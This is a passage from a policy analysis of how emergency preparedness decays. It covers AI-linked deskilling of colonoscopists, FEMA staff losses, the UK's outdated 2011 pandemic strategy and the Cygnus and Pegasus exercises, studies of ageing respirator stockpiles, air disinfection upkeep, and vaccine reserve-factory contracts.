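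Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. Doctors may have improved with experience during that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion*, which looked at AI and clinical reasoning more broadly, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

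Trainees may be more at risk than experienced doctors, because someone who learns with AI may never acquire the unaided skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials and found that AI improved these doctors' adenoma detection while they were using it. The trials do not show how well they will work without AI, which the review calls the priority question for future research.

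### Taking over when an AI system fails

Many safety plans for AI assume that a person will step in if the system breaks down or gives bad advice. That person's unaided skill is a resilience asset, and a more reliable AI gives them fewer chances to practise it. The formula for an asset that fades while unused, h/(h + d), shows how large the effect could be. Suppose again that an unpractised skill halves every six months. If the AI fails once a month on average, the person will have about 90% of the skill left at the first failure. If it fails once every five years, they will have about 13%. An experienced doctor would probably keep far more than that, but would still lose more skill with a more reliable AI.

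The Polish doctors faced a mild version of this problem, because they still worked without AI on alternate dates. Doctors at a hospital that uses AI every day would get no such practice. The hospital might not notice their skills declining, because its results would stay good as long as the software worked.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that losing some unaided skill isn't always harmful, because when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people can focus on other parts. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. Their remedies include scheduled practice with the AI off and separate checks on how well doctors perform with and without it. The separate checks seem especially worthwhile, because a hospital can't tell how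 much practice its doctors need until it has measured what they can do without the AI.

Regular practice without AI maintains doctors' unaided skills, much as rotating stock keeps masks usable, but it may harm some patients. If AI raises adenoma detection by eight percentage points and a hospital switches it off for one examination in ten, doctors will miss adenomas in about eight more patients per 1,000 examined. Simulated examinations would avoid that harm, though they may prepare doctors less well. The harm from practising on real patients would be smaller if AI helps less in everyday use than in trials, as several observational studies suggest.

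This remedy works only while experienced staff remain. Emergency agencies and the small public bodies that test AI models can lose skills much faster through resignations and redundancies than through lack of practice.

### Staff losses at FEMA

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates the US government's response to disasters. GAO's *FEMA Workforce*, published in August 2026, reports that more than 4,300 people left the agency in the 2025 fiscal year, 55% more than the year before. FEMA had about 25,134 employees on average that year, so roughly 17% of its staff left. Agency officials told GAO that they had lost experienced people and institutional knowledge.

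The 17% figure doesn't account for new recruits, and some turnover is normal at an agency that relies heavily on temporary and on-call workers. But replacements restore the headcount long before they gain the experience of the people who left. Suppose everyone is equally likely to leave and FEMA fills every vacancy immediately. If 11% leave each year, roughly the rate before the increase, about 56% of staff will eventually have at least five years' experience. If 17% leave each year, that share falls to about 39%.

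FEMA also did not base its 2025 and 2026 staff cuts on any analysis of its workforce, or check whether it would still have enough people to meet its legal duties, according to GAO. It had rescinded its strategic plan in 2025, which left it without clear goals for its staffing. NNSA knew in 2000 that it had lost its Fogbank experts, so it could budget for relearning their work. FEMA would first have to find out which skills it has lost, and a disaster exercise could reveal only some of them.

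GAO had been reporting staffing problems at FEMA for more than a decade before the 2025 departures made them worse. Its latest findings concern the agency's capacity and planning, and don't show that FEMA has handled any particular disaster badly as a result. GAO made recommendations to FEMA and also asked Congress to act, so that keeping a capable workforce would not depend on the agency alone.

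## Britain's pandemic plan before and after Covid-19

FEMA scrapped its strategic plan in 2025, whereas the British government kept its pandemic plan from November 2011 until Covid-19 arrived without once updating it. A plan can become outdated as the world changes, rather than deteriorating in storage as a mask does, and it can also be wrong from the start. Britain's plan had both faults. Routine updates keep a plan current but can easily miss errors that were there from the start.

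### What the 2011 strategy assumed

The Department of Health wrote the strategy after a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Officials planned for a flu that would make half the population ill and kill 2.5% of those who fell ill if no treatment worked. In *Module 1*, the first report of the UK's Covid-19 inquiry, Baroness Hallett (2024) applied those rates to the 2020 population of about 67 million and calculated that up to 837,500 people would die. The strategy's stated aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

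The planners thought they almost certainly could not contain a new virus abroad or on arrival, and that they could not rely on local measures to buy time. They expected healthy people to carry on as normal and sick people to follow advice to stay at home. Legal restrictions were a last resort, and the planners did not consider anything like a lockdown. As Hallett points out, calling the UK "well prepared" at that time meant that it should have been able to manage deaths on this scale, not that it was ready to prevent them.

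### Why nobody updated it

Three health secretaries were responsible for the strategy between 2011 and 2020. Officials believed it would work for other respiratory diseases too, a view they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Matt Hancock, health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that the strategy's preference for advice over compulsion was a deliberate policy, which the government had reaffirmed in 2017.

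The government's own risk assessments gave ministers little reason to want a second plan. These are the worst cases that officials considered reasonable to plan for:

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic flu | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The low figures came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, caused by a coronavirus that never spread widely. In 2013 an expert committee said another new disease was likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The health department still based its plans on the SARS figures, which Hallett calls a significant error.

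Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 also repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for it and received only interim plans from two public health agencies, dated 2003 and 2014. Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that the unit "did not realistically have the capacity" to plan for several kinds of pandemic. Limited capacity is a fair defence for most of the risks on a long national list, but a weak one for an emergency that officials thought could kill 820,000 people.

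### What Exercise Cygnus found

In October 2016 the government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic. Exercise Cygnus lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health service, local services and several prisons, according to the UK Government's *Annex A* (2020). The evaluators thought the command structures were sound. But they judged the country's plans, policies and capability "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic, according to the UK Government's *Annex B*. They drew 22 detailed lessons from the exercise.

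Officials acted on some of this. In a parliamentary answer republished on Parallel Parliament, a minister credited Cygnus with informing draft emergency legislation and plans to expand the health service in a crisis. The most important suggestion, a review of the 2011 strategy, led to no change. The copy of the report released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) recommends only that "consideration should be given" to a review, and officials could easily accept that wording without carrying one out. The number of completed lessons could therefore be high even though the strategy stayed the same. Preparations for a possible no-deal Brexit probably also took up some of the same officials' time in 2018 and 2019.

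Even if officials had acted on every lesson from Cygnus, they might have missed the main problem, because it was a flu exercise. Before Covid-19, nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown, according to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*. An exercise based on a plan's assumptions can show that the plan is out of date or short of resources, but it is unlikely to show that the assumptions are wrong.

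### Out of date, or wrong from the start?

Hallett found four major flaws in the strategy. It gave too little thought to preventing spread, covered only one type of pandemic, did not properly consider whether the response would be proportionate, and lacked an effective economic and social strategy. All four date from 2011, eight years after SARS had shown that a coronavirus could be dangerous. The Inquiry, quoted in City AM, called the plan "outdated", but a 2019 edition with the same assumptions would have failed in much the same way.

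Other weaknesses did develop over time. By 2020 health inequalities had widened, and hospitals and social care were running close to full capacity in normal times, which left little room for a surge.

The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* puts the most common criticism in its title. Hancock told the Inquiry that planning for flu was a smaller mistake than planning to deal with a disaster instead of preventing it. He has an obvious interest in blaming a plan he inherited, and he had been responsible for it for about 18 months before Covid-19. But he has a point, since under the plan Britain would also have accepted mass deaths from a severe flu. Hallett, however, accepts that whether a virus can be suppressed depends on the virus and the medicines available, and that flu was and remains the greatest pandemic risk. Planning for flu was reasonable, but Britain should also have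 planned for other kinds of pandemic.

The formula for an asset that must still work when an emergency comes can include this kind of error. If a plan suits only a share m of possible pandemics, the chance that it is both current and suitable when the first one arrives is

P = m × h / (h + d)

Suppose pandemics come at a rate of 2% a year, plans go out of date at a rate of 10% a year, and a flu plan suits half of all pandemics. Without upkeep, the chance that a flu plan will be up to date and suit the next pandemic when it comes is about 8%. Widening the plan to suit every pandemic, still without upkeep, raises the chance to 17%. Keeping the flu plan perfectly up to date instead raises it to 50%, which is the most that upkeep alone can achieve.

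### What officials were able to use

Officials can reasonably defend parts of the preparation. England held about 50,000 pallets of medicines and supplies for a flu pandemic, roughly half of them protective equipment and hygiene products, according to a government document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) also made its Brexit stockpile available from 5 February 2020, almost seven weeks before the first lockdown, according to its witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). When journalists alleged that the pandemic stock had been kept in a smoke-damaged warehouse, DHSC (2020) replied that the contents were undamaged.

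The draft flu bill also gave ministers the initial framework for the Coronavirus Act 2020, although the government now says the bill's powers were not sufficient for Covid-19. Officials reused mostly what depended least on the type of virus, such as gloves, gowns and legal drafting.

The Inquiry's July 2026 report on procurement is much less favourable. Pharmacists had to buy their own protective equipment, which Hallett called "a major failure in planning" (Krol, 2026, *Pharmacists having to procure their own pandemic PPE*). She also wants a standing pool of officials trained in emergency buying (Civil Service World, 2026, *Covid Inquiry*). In its response to her first report, the UK Government accepted that the country had been less prepared than it should have been.

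### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended a new strategy and a UK-wide exercise at least every three years. The next big rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, came nine years after Cygnus. Ministers said beforehand that it would be the largest pandemic simulation in UK history and would involve every government department, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th September 2025* (2025).

Over three days in September and October 2025, participants worked through the emergence, containment and mitigation of an invented enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis, according to a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). The organisers planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026 and promised a public report that winter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January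 2026* (2026).

The choice of virus dealt with the main weakness of Cygnus, because participants could not fall back on a flu plan. They also had no immediate access to vaccines or treatments. The early findings, which the UK Government (2026) included in its new pandemic strategy, are fairly basic. Local bodies needed clearer guidance on who decides what, and social care needed clearer advice on infection control. There were also gaps in fit testing, which checks that a respirator seals against the wearer's face. Fit testing matters a great deal because the country's pandemic stockpile held 63.2 million high-grade FFP3 respirators in May 2025, according to a figure released on request by SCCL (2025), the company that runs the health service's supply chain.

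Some of this was known before Pegasus. In a smaller, earlier rehearsal, 17 of the local forums that coordinate emergency planning complained of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*.

### Money, review dates and owners

The new strategy appeared on 25 March 2026, although some of the trade press reported it in April (e.g. Hornbeck 2026, *UK Health Security Agency to expand PPE stockpile*). The government says about £1 billion of health protection funding supports it during the current spending period. That period covers day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and capital budgets until 2029–30, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. Spread over three or four years, that is between £250 million and £330 million a year. Later funding depends on future spending reviews.

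The table lists the strategy's commitments for the parts that need regular upkeep. UKHSA is the UK Health Security Agency, the government's public health agency.

| Part | Money | Review or test | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole strategy (England) | About £1 billion, this spending period only | 2028 | DHSC |
| Protective equipment | Continued investment, no sum | Distribution plans at least yearly, target quantities "regularly" | DHSC |
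| Vaccines and medicines | Continued investment, no sum | "Regularly" | DHSC, with UKHSA |
| Central government's operating plan | No sum | "Regularly" | Cabinet Office |
| Health exercises | No sum | "Regularly" | DHSC, UKHSA and NHS England |
| Draft law for all types of pandemic | No sum | Draft due by March 2027, then "on a regular basis" | DHSC |

Every part of the new strategy has an owner, but the 2011 strategy had owners too. The firm dates are more valuable, because Parliament can see when officials miss one, whereas a promise to review something "regularly" sets no deadline. The strategy schedules better departmental plans and regular exercises as long-term actions for 2028 to 2030, but the day-to-day funding runs out in March 2029, before that period ends.

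The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local emergency services and councils to maintain emergency plans. It was in force the whole time the 2011 pandemic strategy was in place, so a legal duty to have a plan doesn't guarantee that the plan will be good.

DHSC is moving towards rotating its stock of protective equipment, which it calls dynamic stockpiling. If the 63.2 million respirators last five years, hospitals would have to take about 12.6 million a year from the reserve to use them all before they expire.

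The medicines are harder for outsiders to check. On 15 July 2026 a health minister said that the department does not routinely publish which medicines it holds and keeps its stockpiles under "regular review", according to the UK Parliament's *NHS* (2026). Four weeks later DHSC (2026) published an account of its medical stockpiles, covering their purpose, the types it holds for pandemics and other emergencies, and its contracts with suppliers. The account gives the stockpiles a public owner, which is an improvement but does not guarantee a yearly budget or a fixed review date.

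### How a plan decays

Defences first decay when the people responsible for them leave. Hancock, Hammond, the chief medical officer, the chief scientific adviser and the two health officials in charge of pandemic preparedness had all taken up their posts in 2016 or later, after the department published the strategy. Sally Davies, who had been chief medical officer since 2010, left about three months before Covid-19 appeared.

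Contact lists go out of date faster than strategies. If a fifth of the people on a list change jobs each year, 80% of the entries are still right after one year, 51% after three and 13% after nine, which is how long passed between the Cygnus and Pegasus exercises. A national exercise every three years is therefore frequent enough to test a strategy but much too rare to keep phone numbers current. Officials could check the numbers every few months at almost no cost.

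Minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) record a meeting about the UK's stock of pandemic medicines. A supplier could deliver antivirals within the financial year only if UKHSA ordered them that month, but the agency was still waiting for approval. The antibiotics order was waiting for Scotland to confirm how much it wanted. Intensive-care medicines had a red rating for resilience, and the board had to ask the health department what its policy was on stockpiling them. A plan that only lists antivirals and antibiotics as available would not show these delays.

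Failure to act on the lessons of an exercise is the easiest kind of decay to hide, because holding the exercise looks like progress. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks the government's work on the Inquiry's recommendations, and officials last updated the page in late November 2026. A similar dashboard for the lessons of Exercise Pegasus would make it harder for a future government to neglect them.

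### What it costs to keep a plan current

No good figure exists for the yearly cost of keeping a national pandemic plan up to date. The 2026 strategy has no separate budget for exercises, and most of the cost is the time of staff already paid from other budgets.

By a rough calculation, Cygnus took up about 2,850 working days (950 people for three days), or £1.4 million at an assumed £500 a day. Pegasus had thousands of participants. If 5,000 people each spent three days on it, their time cost £7.5 million at the same rate, and preparation and evaluation could easily have cost as much again. An exercise of that size every three years would cost £5 million a year. Twenty full-time officials to revise the plan and check that lessons are acted on, at £100,000 each including overheads, would add £2 million.

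The total of £7 million a year could be too high or too low by a factor of three, and it leaves out the cost of hospitals and councils maintaining their own plans. It is less than 3% of what the government now spends each year on the wider programme. Hammond's unit may well have lacked the staff to plan for more than one kind of pandemic, but on these figures those staff would have been among the cheapest parts of the preparation.

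## Respirators, air disinfection and standby factories against engineered pandemics

Britain's flu plan suited only some possible pandemics. A mask that filters the air works against more of them, because it stops airborne particles whatever virus they carry. This matters more as AI gets better at biology. Chatbots can explain laboratory methods and help troubleshoot experiments, and specialised models can propose new proteins. Someone trying to cause a pandemic could use this help to alter a virus so that existing vaccines no longer worked against it, but changing its genes would do little to get it through a filter.

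Funders worried about AI, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and more recently the OpenAI Foundation, have taken an interest in defences that work against any airborne pathogen. *Respirator Stockpile Advocacy*, published by BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, proposes a campaign to persuade one government to stock enough respirators to protect critical workers for six months. Such defences do nothing against diseases that spread through food or water. They also decay in different ways. Masks deteriorate in storage, ultraviolet lamps and air filters wear out with use, and a standby factory can lose its skilled staff.

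### Do old masks still filter?

Greenawald, Moore and colleagues (2021) compiled inventories from 20 American stockpiles holding about 53 million respirators in total, and found that 69% of the respirators had been there for five to ten years (*Developing a methodology to collect empirical data that informs policy and practices*). Many disposable respirators have a shelf life of five years.

The main study of how stockpiled respirators age is *Inhalation and Exhalation Resistance and Filtration Performance of Stockpiled Air-Purifying Respirators* (Greenawald, Moore and Yorio, 2020). The researchers, who work for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US agency that approves respirators, tested 3,971 respirators from ten stockpiles. They took about 43 from each of 93 production lots, using three to measure how hard it was to breathe and 40 to measure how many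 fine particles got through. An N95 mask passes the filtration test if it lets through less than 5% of the particles. In all, 3,895 respirators (98%) passed, although every model with a stated shelf life was past it.

Of the 76 respirators that failed, 74 came from three lots that Kimberly-Clark made in 2007, and the other two came from the remaining 90 lots. In one of the three bad lots, all 40 respirators failed. Because failures were concentrated in so few lots, every mask in an old box most likely filters well, but there is a small chance that many or all of them don't, rather than a separate 2% risk for each mask.

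Visual inspection would not have found the bad lots, because none of the masks that failed had visible damage. All 66 masks with visible faults passed. Storage conditions also explained little. One stockpile had kept its masks in an outdoor trailer for at least seven years, and some had grown mould, but all 160 tested for filtration passed. Mouldy masks are still unsafe to wear, because breathing in mould is harmful. The masks in that stockpile dated from 2003, which made them at least 13 years old. *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* (Moore, Greenawald and Cichowicz, 2025) gives the age range in the study as 5 to 12 years, which seems to leave out the oldest.

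An earlier study, *Evaluation of the filtration performance of 21 N95 filtering face piece respirators*, had similar results. Of 21 models stored for up to ten years, 19 still met the standard on average, and those stored longest were no more likely to fail.

If 2% of masks fail after roughly ten years, the average loss is about 0.2% a year. A five-year shelf life implies 20% a year, a hundred times as much. The rate at which masks become unusable lies somewhere between the two, because a mask also has to seal against the face.

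### Straps and seals

*Evaluation of Fit and Strap Extension Performance of Stockpiled Filtering Facepiece Respirators* (Greenawald, Moore and Yorio, 2021) tested the fit of 293 masks from one state's stockpile, all 9 to 13 years old. Volunteers put each mask on four times while a machine compared the number of particles inside and outside it. Passing required at least 100 times as many particles in the air outside the mask as in the air inside. The machine was set to ignore particles coming through the filter, so the test measured only leaks around the edge.

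Of the stored masks, 55% fitted in at least one of the four attempts, compared with 67% of new ones. The new masks did badly partly because the researchers did not match mask sizes to faces. One Kimberly-Clark model accounts for essentially the whole gap between stored and new masks. Its stored masks fitted about 9% of volunteers, compared with 58% for new ones, and nine could not be tested because their straps broke. The other lots still varied widely. One lot of a 3M model fitted 32% of volunteers, compared with 76% for new masks, while a 13-year-old lot of another 3M model did better than new masks.

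Temperature may have contributed to the Kimberly-Clark problem. The company recommends storage at 68 to 77°F, but the warehouse was outside that range about two-thirds of the time. It was almost always within the much wider range that 3M recommends. Stockpile managers without good climate control should probably buy the more tolerant product, even if it costs a little more.

In May 2020 NIOSH warned that the straps and filters of stockpiled masks might have degraded, according to *NIOSH Issues Alert About Damaged Head Straps on Stockpiled FFRs* (2020) from AIHA, an association for workplace health specialists. Broken straps are hard to deal with in an emergency because replacing one cancels the mask's approval and can spoil the fit. NIOSH therefore advised replacing straps only after the undamaged masks had run out.

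### Expired by law

A respirator past its shelf life loses NIOSH approval even if it still works, so American employers can no longer give it to workers who are legally required to have respiratory protection. NIOSH cannot extend a manufacturer's expiry date, as Moore and colleagues explain, so respirators have no equivalent of the federal programme that tests old drugs and gives them new dates. Owners can still use expired respirators for training and fit testing, or hand them out for protection against smoky air.

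The rules loosen in a declared public health emergency, when the Food and Drug Administration can authorise hospitals to use selected expired models. In February 2020 US health officials listed nine models from the ageing study that employers could consider using past their dates during the shortage. The law therefore reduces a stockpile's value in an emergency much less than the dates suggest. But hospitals can't rely on an exemption in the first days of an outbreak, and managers deciding before an outbreak whether to keep old masks don't know which models officials will accept.

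Regular testing would help and need not use many masks. In *Quality Assurance Sampling Plans in US Stockpiles for Personal Protective Equipment*, Dubaniewicz, Rottach and Yorio simulated lots of 100,000 items in which a fixed number went bad each year, and drew 32 at a time for testing. When 0.25% went bad each year, annual tests over 15 years detected the decline in 98% of simulations, and tests every four years detected it in 79%. The annual tests use up about 500 masks, or 0.5% of the lot.

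This measure is lenient, since the researchers counted any downward trend as detection. Over five years, annual tests missed the same decline more than a third of the time. But very bad lots would be much easier to spot. In the best of the three Kimberly-Clark lots, 9 of 40 masks failed, and a sample of 32 from such a lot would include at least one failure more than 99.9% of the time. Laboratory time would cost more than the masks, but a lot of 100,000 is worth about $100,000, so testing could easily pay for itself if it delayed replacement by a few years.

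### Masks for 50 million workers

The United States has about 50 million essential workers, according to *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. In 2022 the national stockpile held about 540 million N95 masks, which would last less than 11 days if each of those workers used one a day.

Giving 50 million people one mask a day for 180 days would take 9 billion masks. At $1 each, the stock would cost $9 billion, and replacing it every five years as it expires would cost $1.8 billion a year before storage. Rotation can keep that many masks in date only if people use 1.8 billion a year in normal times. *Masks via Mail* (Watney, 2022) suggested creating demand by posting free masks from the stockpile to American homes, at about $280 million a year for 270 million masks. That would keep at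 most 1.35 billion masks in date, or 27 days' supply. The estimate of 270 million masks also looks too low for the offer the paper describes. If half of America's roughly 130 million households ordered ten masks every quarter, they would use 2.6 billion a year.

The memo instead recommends elastomeric half-mask respirators, which are reusable and have a flexible rubber or silicone facepiece and replaceable filters. Each costs $20 to $40 and can last a worker for thousands of shifts. The facepiece often has a shelf life of ten years and the filters five. The memo puts the cost at around $3 per worker per year, or $150 million a year for all 50 million workers. The stock would need 1.5% of the warehouse space that the equivalent disposables need.

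The $3 figure works for the cheapest models. A $20 respirator with one $10 filter change over ten years costs $3 a year, but a $40 one costs $5. Workers who can't use these respirators because of a beard or for religious reasons need powered ones, which blow filtered air into a hood and cost far more. Walker, Straus and colleagues (2024), in *The Major Role of Reusable Respirators in Increasing Respiratory Protection*, a report on a meeting at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, cite a recommendation that powered models make up 10% of government stockpiles. The table shows how much these assumptions matter, assuming a powered respirator costs roughly $1,000 and lasts about ten years.

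| Stock for 50 million workers | Cost per year ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Disposables for 180 days, replaced every 5 years | 1,800 |
| Disposables for 180 days, tested and kept for 10 years | 900 (plus testing) |
| Reusables at $3 per worker | 150 |
| Reusables at $5 per worker | 250 |
| Reusables at $3, with powered models for 10% of workers | 635 |

Reusables are cheaper in every row, but including powered models reduces their advantage from twelvefold to less than threefold. Keeping the disposables for ten years would reduce it further, to about 1.4-fold. The gap also narrows in a pandemic. Walker and colleagues quote estimates of $30 to $180 per person for a year of pandemic use, against $62.50 to $392.50 for N95s, so reusables cost roughly half as much rather than a twelfth.

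There is some evidence that the filters can last longer than five years. In the NIOSH ageing study, all 160 samples of a 2006 filter for reusable respirators passed the filtration test. However, the samples were all one model and came from only two stockpiles.

The Federation of American Scientists memo puts the chance of a future pandemic at 4% to 11% or more over 20 years. At a constant rate, the average wait would be roughly 170 to 490 years. Upkeep over that time would cost $26 billion to $74 billion at $150 million a year, or $310 billion to $880 billion at $1.8 billion a year. The memo's estimate is based on history, which doesn't include whatever AI adds to the risk, so the wait could be much shorter.

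### Fit, cleaning and acceptance

Owning a respirator doesn't guarantee that it fits. American employers must test the fit before a worker first uses a tight-fitting respirator and at least once a year afterwards. At an assumed $30 each, 50 million tests would cost $1.5 billion, ten times the yearly cost of the respirators. Employers who stockpile respirators without using them can avoid this cost in normal times, but everyone would need a test at once when a pandemic began. Testing 50 million people would take 20,000 testers 125 days if each tested 20 people a day.

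Disposable masks need the same fit tests, so the testing requirement is no reason to prefer them. People at the Johns Hopkins meeting thought a good fit was easier to get with an elastomeric respirator than with an N95, but that it was harder to get outside hospitals, where workers have less help. The safety regulator has relaxed its rules in past pandemics, and the memo sensibly recommends that it say in advance when it would do so again. Reusable respirators that haven't been fit-tested would probably protect many people better than no respirator, but planners shouldn't count all 50 million workers as fully protected.

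Hospitals also need someone to disinfect the facepieces between uses and somewhere to do it. According to the memo, early NIOSH results suggest that workers can disinfect them safely, but Walker and colleagues still ask for more research on cleaning, storage and fit. Older models also let out unfiltered breath, which maintenance can't fix, so they may not protect patients from an infected nurse. Newer ones filter air in both directions, so an older stock could become obsolete in hospitals while every part still works.

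Health workers view reusable respirators more favourably than their appearance might suggest. The 1,152 surveyed in 2016 preferred elastomeric respirators to N95s in high-risk situations. In a larger survey in 2021, about half preferred elastomeric or powered models, and the most common complaint about elastomeric ones was that they made it hard to communicate. The Johns Hopkins report concludes from the 2016 survey that acceptance is not a barrier in healthcare. That seems too strong, since the later survey implies that about half did not prefer a reusable model. The meeting also included manufacturers, who have an interest in selling reusables. Hospitals would learn more by having some staff use reusables every day, which would also keep those staff practised at fitting and cleaning them.

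The memo proposes keeping the respirators in workplaces and making them a condition of federal preparedness money. Finland has a similar arrangement for its shelters, whose owners neglect filters they never need. Respirators are much easier to maintain, because a manager can keep a small firm's supply in a cardboard box and replace the filters every five years. But without inspections, a good share of those boxes will probably be empty or contain expired filters by the second decade.

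### Ultraviolet light and air filters

Unlike respirators, which people have to wear properly, air disinfection protects everyone in a room without requiring them to do anything. Germicidal ultraviolet light damages the genetic material of microbes so that they can't multiply. Conventional lamps emit light at a wavelength of about 254 nanometres, which can hurt eyes and skin, so installers aim it at the air above people's heads. Newer "far-UVC" lamps emit light at about 222 nanometres. This light barely penetrates living skin, so it can shine into an occupied room within exposure limits, though it also produces a little ozone. Air purifiers push air through a fine filter that traps particles.

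Air disinfection equipment wears out mainly through use. A conventional ultraviolet lamp is typically rated for about 9,000 hours, which is just over a year if it is always on, or four and a half years in a classroom that uses it for 2,000 hours a year. Far-UVC lamps vary more, lasting from a few thousand hours to more than 10,000. Purifier filters commonly need replacing every six to twelve months, and sooner in dusty air.

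Electricity is a small part of the cost. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a classroom running a 40-watt ultraviolet fixture for 2,000 hours a year would spend $12 on power, plus $11 a year for a $50 lamp replaced every four and a half years. A 50-watt purifier run for the same hours would use $15 of electricity and perhaps $60 of filters. A yearly visit from a technician to clean the ultraviolet lamp and measure its output could easily cost $100, more than the power and lamps together. The visit is tempting to skip because an old lamp can still glow after its germicidal output has dropped and dust has blocked some of what remains.

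Owners could leave the equipment off until a pandemic starts. The lamps would then last for many years, but nobody would notice a broken fan or a fixture that a builder had disconnected. Running the equipment every day costs more but gives people cleaner air. Daily use is probably worth the cost for purifiers, since they also remove smoke and other pollution. Whether it is worth it for ultraviolet fixtures depends more on how much ordinary illness they prevent.

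The evidence that germicidal ultraviolet light prevents infections is mixed. In hospital studies in Peru and South Africa, researchers piped air from tuberculosis wards to guinea pigs, and ultraviolet light near the ceiling prevented roughly 70 to 80% of infections among the animals. Far-UVC has removed more than 90% of airborne bacteria in a room-sized test chamber. But a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet in South Australian care homes, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, found no significant reduction in respiratory infections on its main measure, although a secondary analysis found modestly fewer. Residents also infect one another in places the lamps don't reach, so the light may still have killed viruses where it was installed, but the trial suggests that laboratory results overstate how many infections a building would avoid.

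For now, reusable respirators are the safer purchase for a government that can afford only one of these. Ultraviolet light could prove more valuable because it needs no cooperation from the public, but it first needs larger trials that count infections. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that future preparedness grants could also require employers to install ultraviolet light or the capacity to increase ventilation sharply. If grants do require this, they should cover servicing as well as installation.

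### The American reserve plants

A government can't stockpile a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, but it can pay manufacturers to keep factories ready to make one. The US government tried this in 2012, when it committed about $400 million to three centres that would develop and make vaccines in an emergency. Emergent BioSolutions ran one in Baltimore, Novartis ran one in North Carolina, and the Texas A&M University System ran the third.

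The Baltimore plant had little experience of large-scale production when Covid-19 arrived. In 2020 the government gave Emergent an order worth about $628 million, mostly to reserve space there, and the plant made ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. In early 2021 material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, ruining enough for up to 15 million doses. Inspectors found poor cleaning and inadequately trained staff, and production stopped for months. A congressional investigation later found that ingredients for nearly 400 million doses had gone to waste. The government and Emergent ended their contract in November 2021.

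This was partly a failure of upkeep. The government had paid for a building and equipment, but large-scale production also requires experienced workers, as the engineers who restarted Fogbank found. Hiring quickly in 2020 could not supply that experience. Making two similar vaccines in the same plant was a separate mistake, and would have been risky even with an experienced workforce.

The North Carolina plant fared better. It passed to the vaccine maker Seqirus, whose staff make seasonal flu vaccine there for customers every year. Like Helsinki's swimming hall, it is in regular use rather than standing idle. But a plant designed for flu vaccine may not suit a new kind of pathogen.

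### Europe's reservation contracts

The European Union pays €160 million a year to reserve vaccine production, according to the European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations of the Health Emergency Preparedness* (2025). The network, called EU FAB, covers six plants and three vaccine technologies and can supply up to 325 million doses a year. This is about €0.49 a year for each dose of annual capacity. The EU would pay for the doses separately.

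The six plants belong to Pfizer and four smaller companies in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain. In quiet years, the companies must keep their facilities up to date and their staff trained, monitor their supply chains, and stockpile materials where necessary, according to *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023) from HaDEA, the agency that manages the contracts. These duties address several of the weaknesses that inspectors found in Baltimore. Because the work is spread over six plants, contamination at one need not stop the others.

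But at 325 million doses a year, this network alone would need nearly three years to make two doses for each of the union's roughly 450 million people, though other factories would presumably join in. A contract also doesn't guarantee that the plants would perform. The best check would be for each plant to make a real batch every year or two and let inspectors test it.

The EU has also found that companies don't always accept payment to stay ready to supply drugs. In pilots with 23 member states, it offered manufacturers of rarely used antimicrobials a guaranteed annual income if they kept production going and could deliver orders within 24 hours. By March 2025, none of the pilots had led to an agreement with a producer.

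The EU plans to combine stocks of masks and gloves for immediate use with readiness to produce more. The European Commission's *HERA to launch three new funding actions to strengthen EU health preparedness* announced a three-year, €34 million pilot, with the tender planned for May 2026. Suppliers with factories in Europe would hold stocks that the EU has first claim on. When the EU buys some, the supplier would have to either refill the stock or reserve the same amount of production.

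A smaller, €6 million project will study whether companies can store the active ingredients of medicines in bulk for long periods and quickly turn them into finished doses. The raw American smallpox vaccine stranded in Denmark showed why finishing doses quickly matters.

### Storing goods or paying for readiness

How much a country needs to store depends on how fast factories can respond. Manufacturers need about three months or more to raise respirator production to meet a surge, as Greenawald and colleagues noted in their survey of stockpiles. The minimum stock is then

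stock needed = daily use × days until new production meets demand

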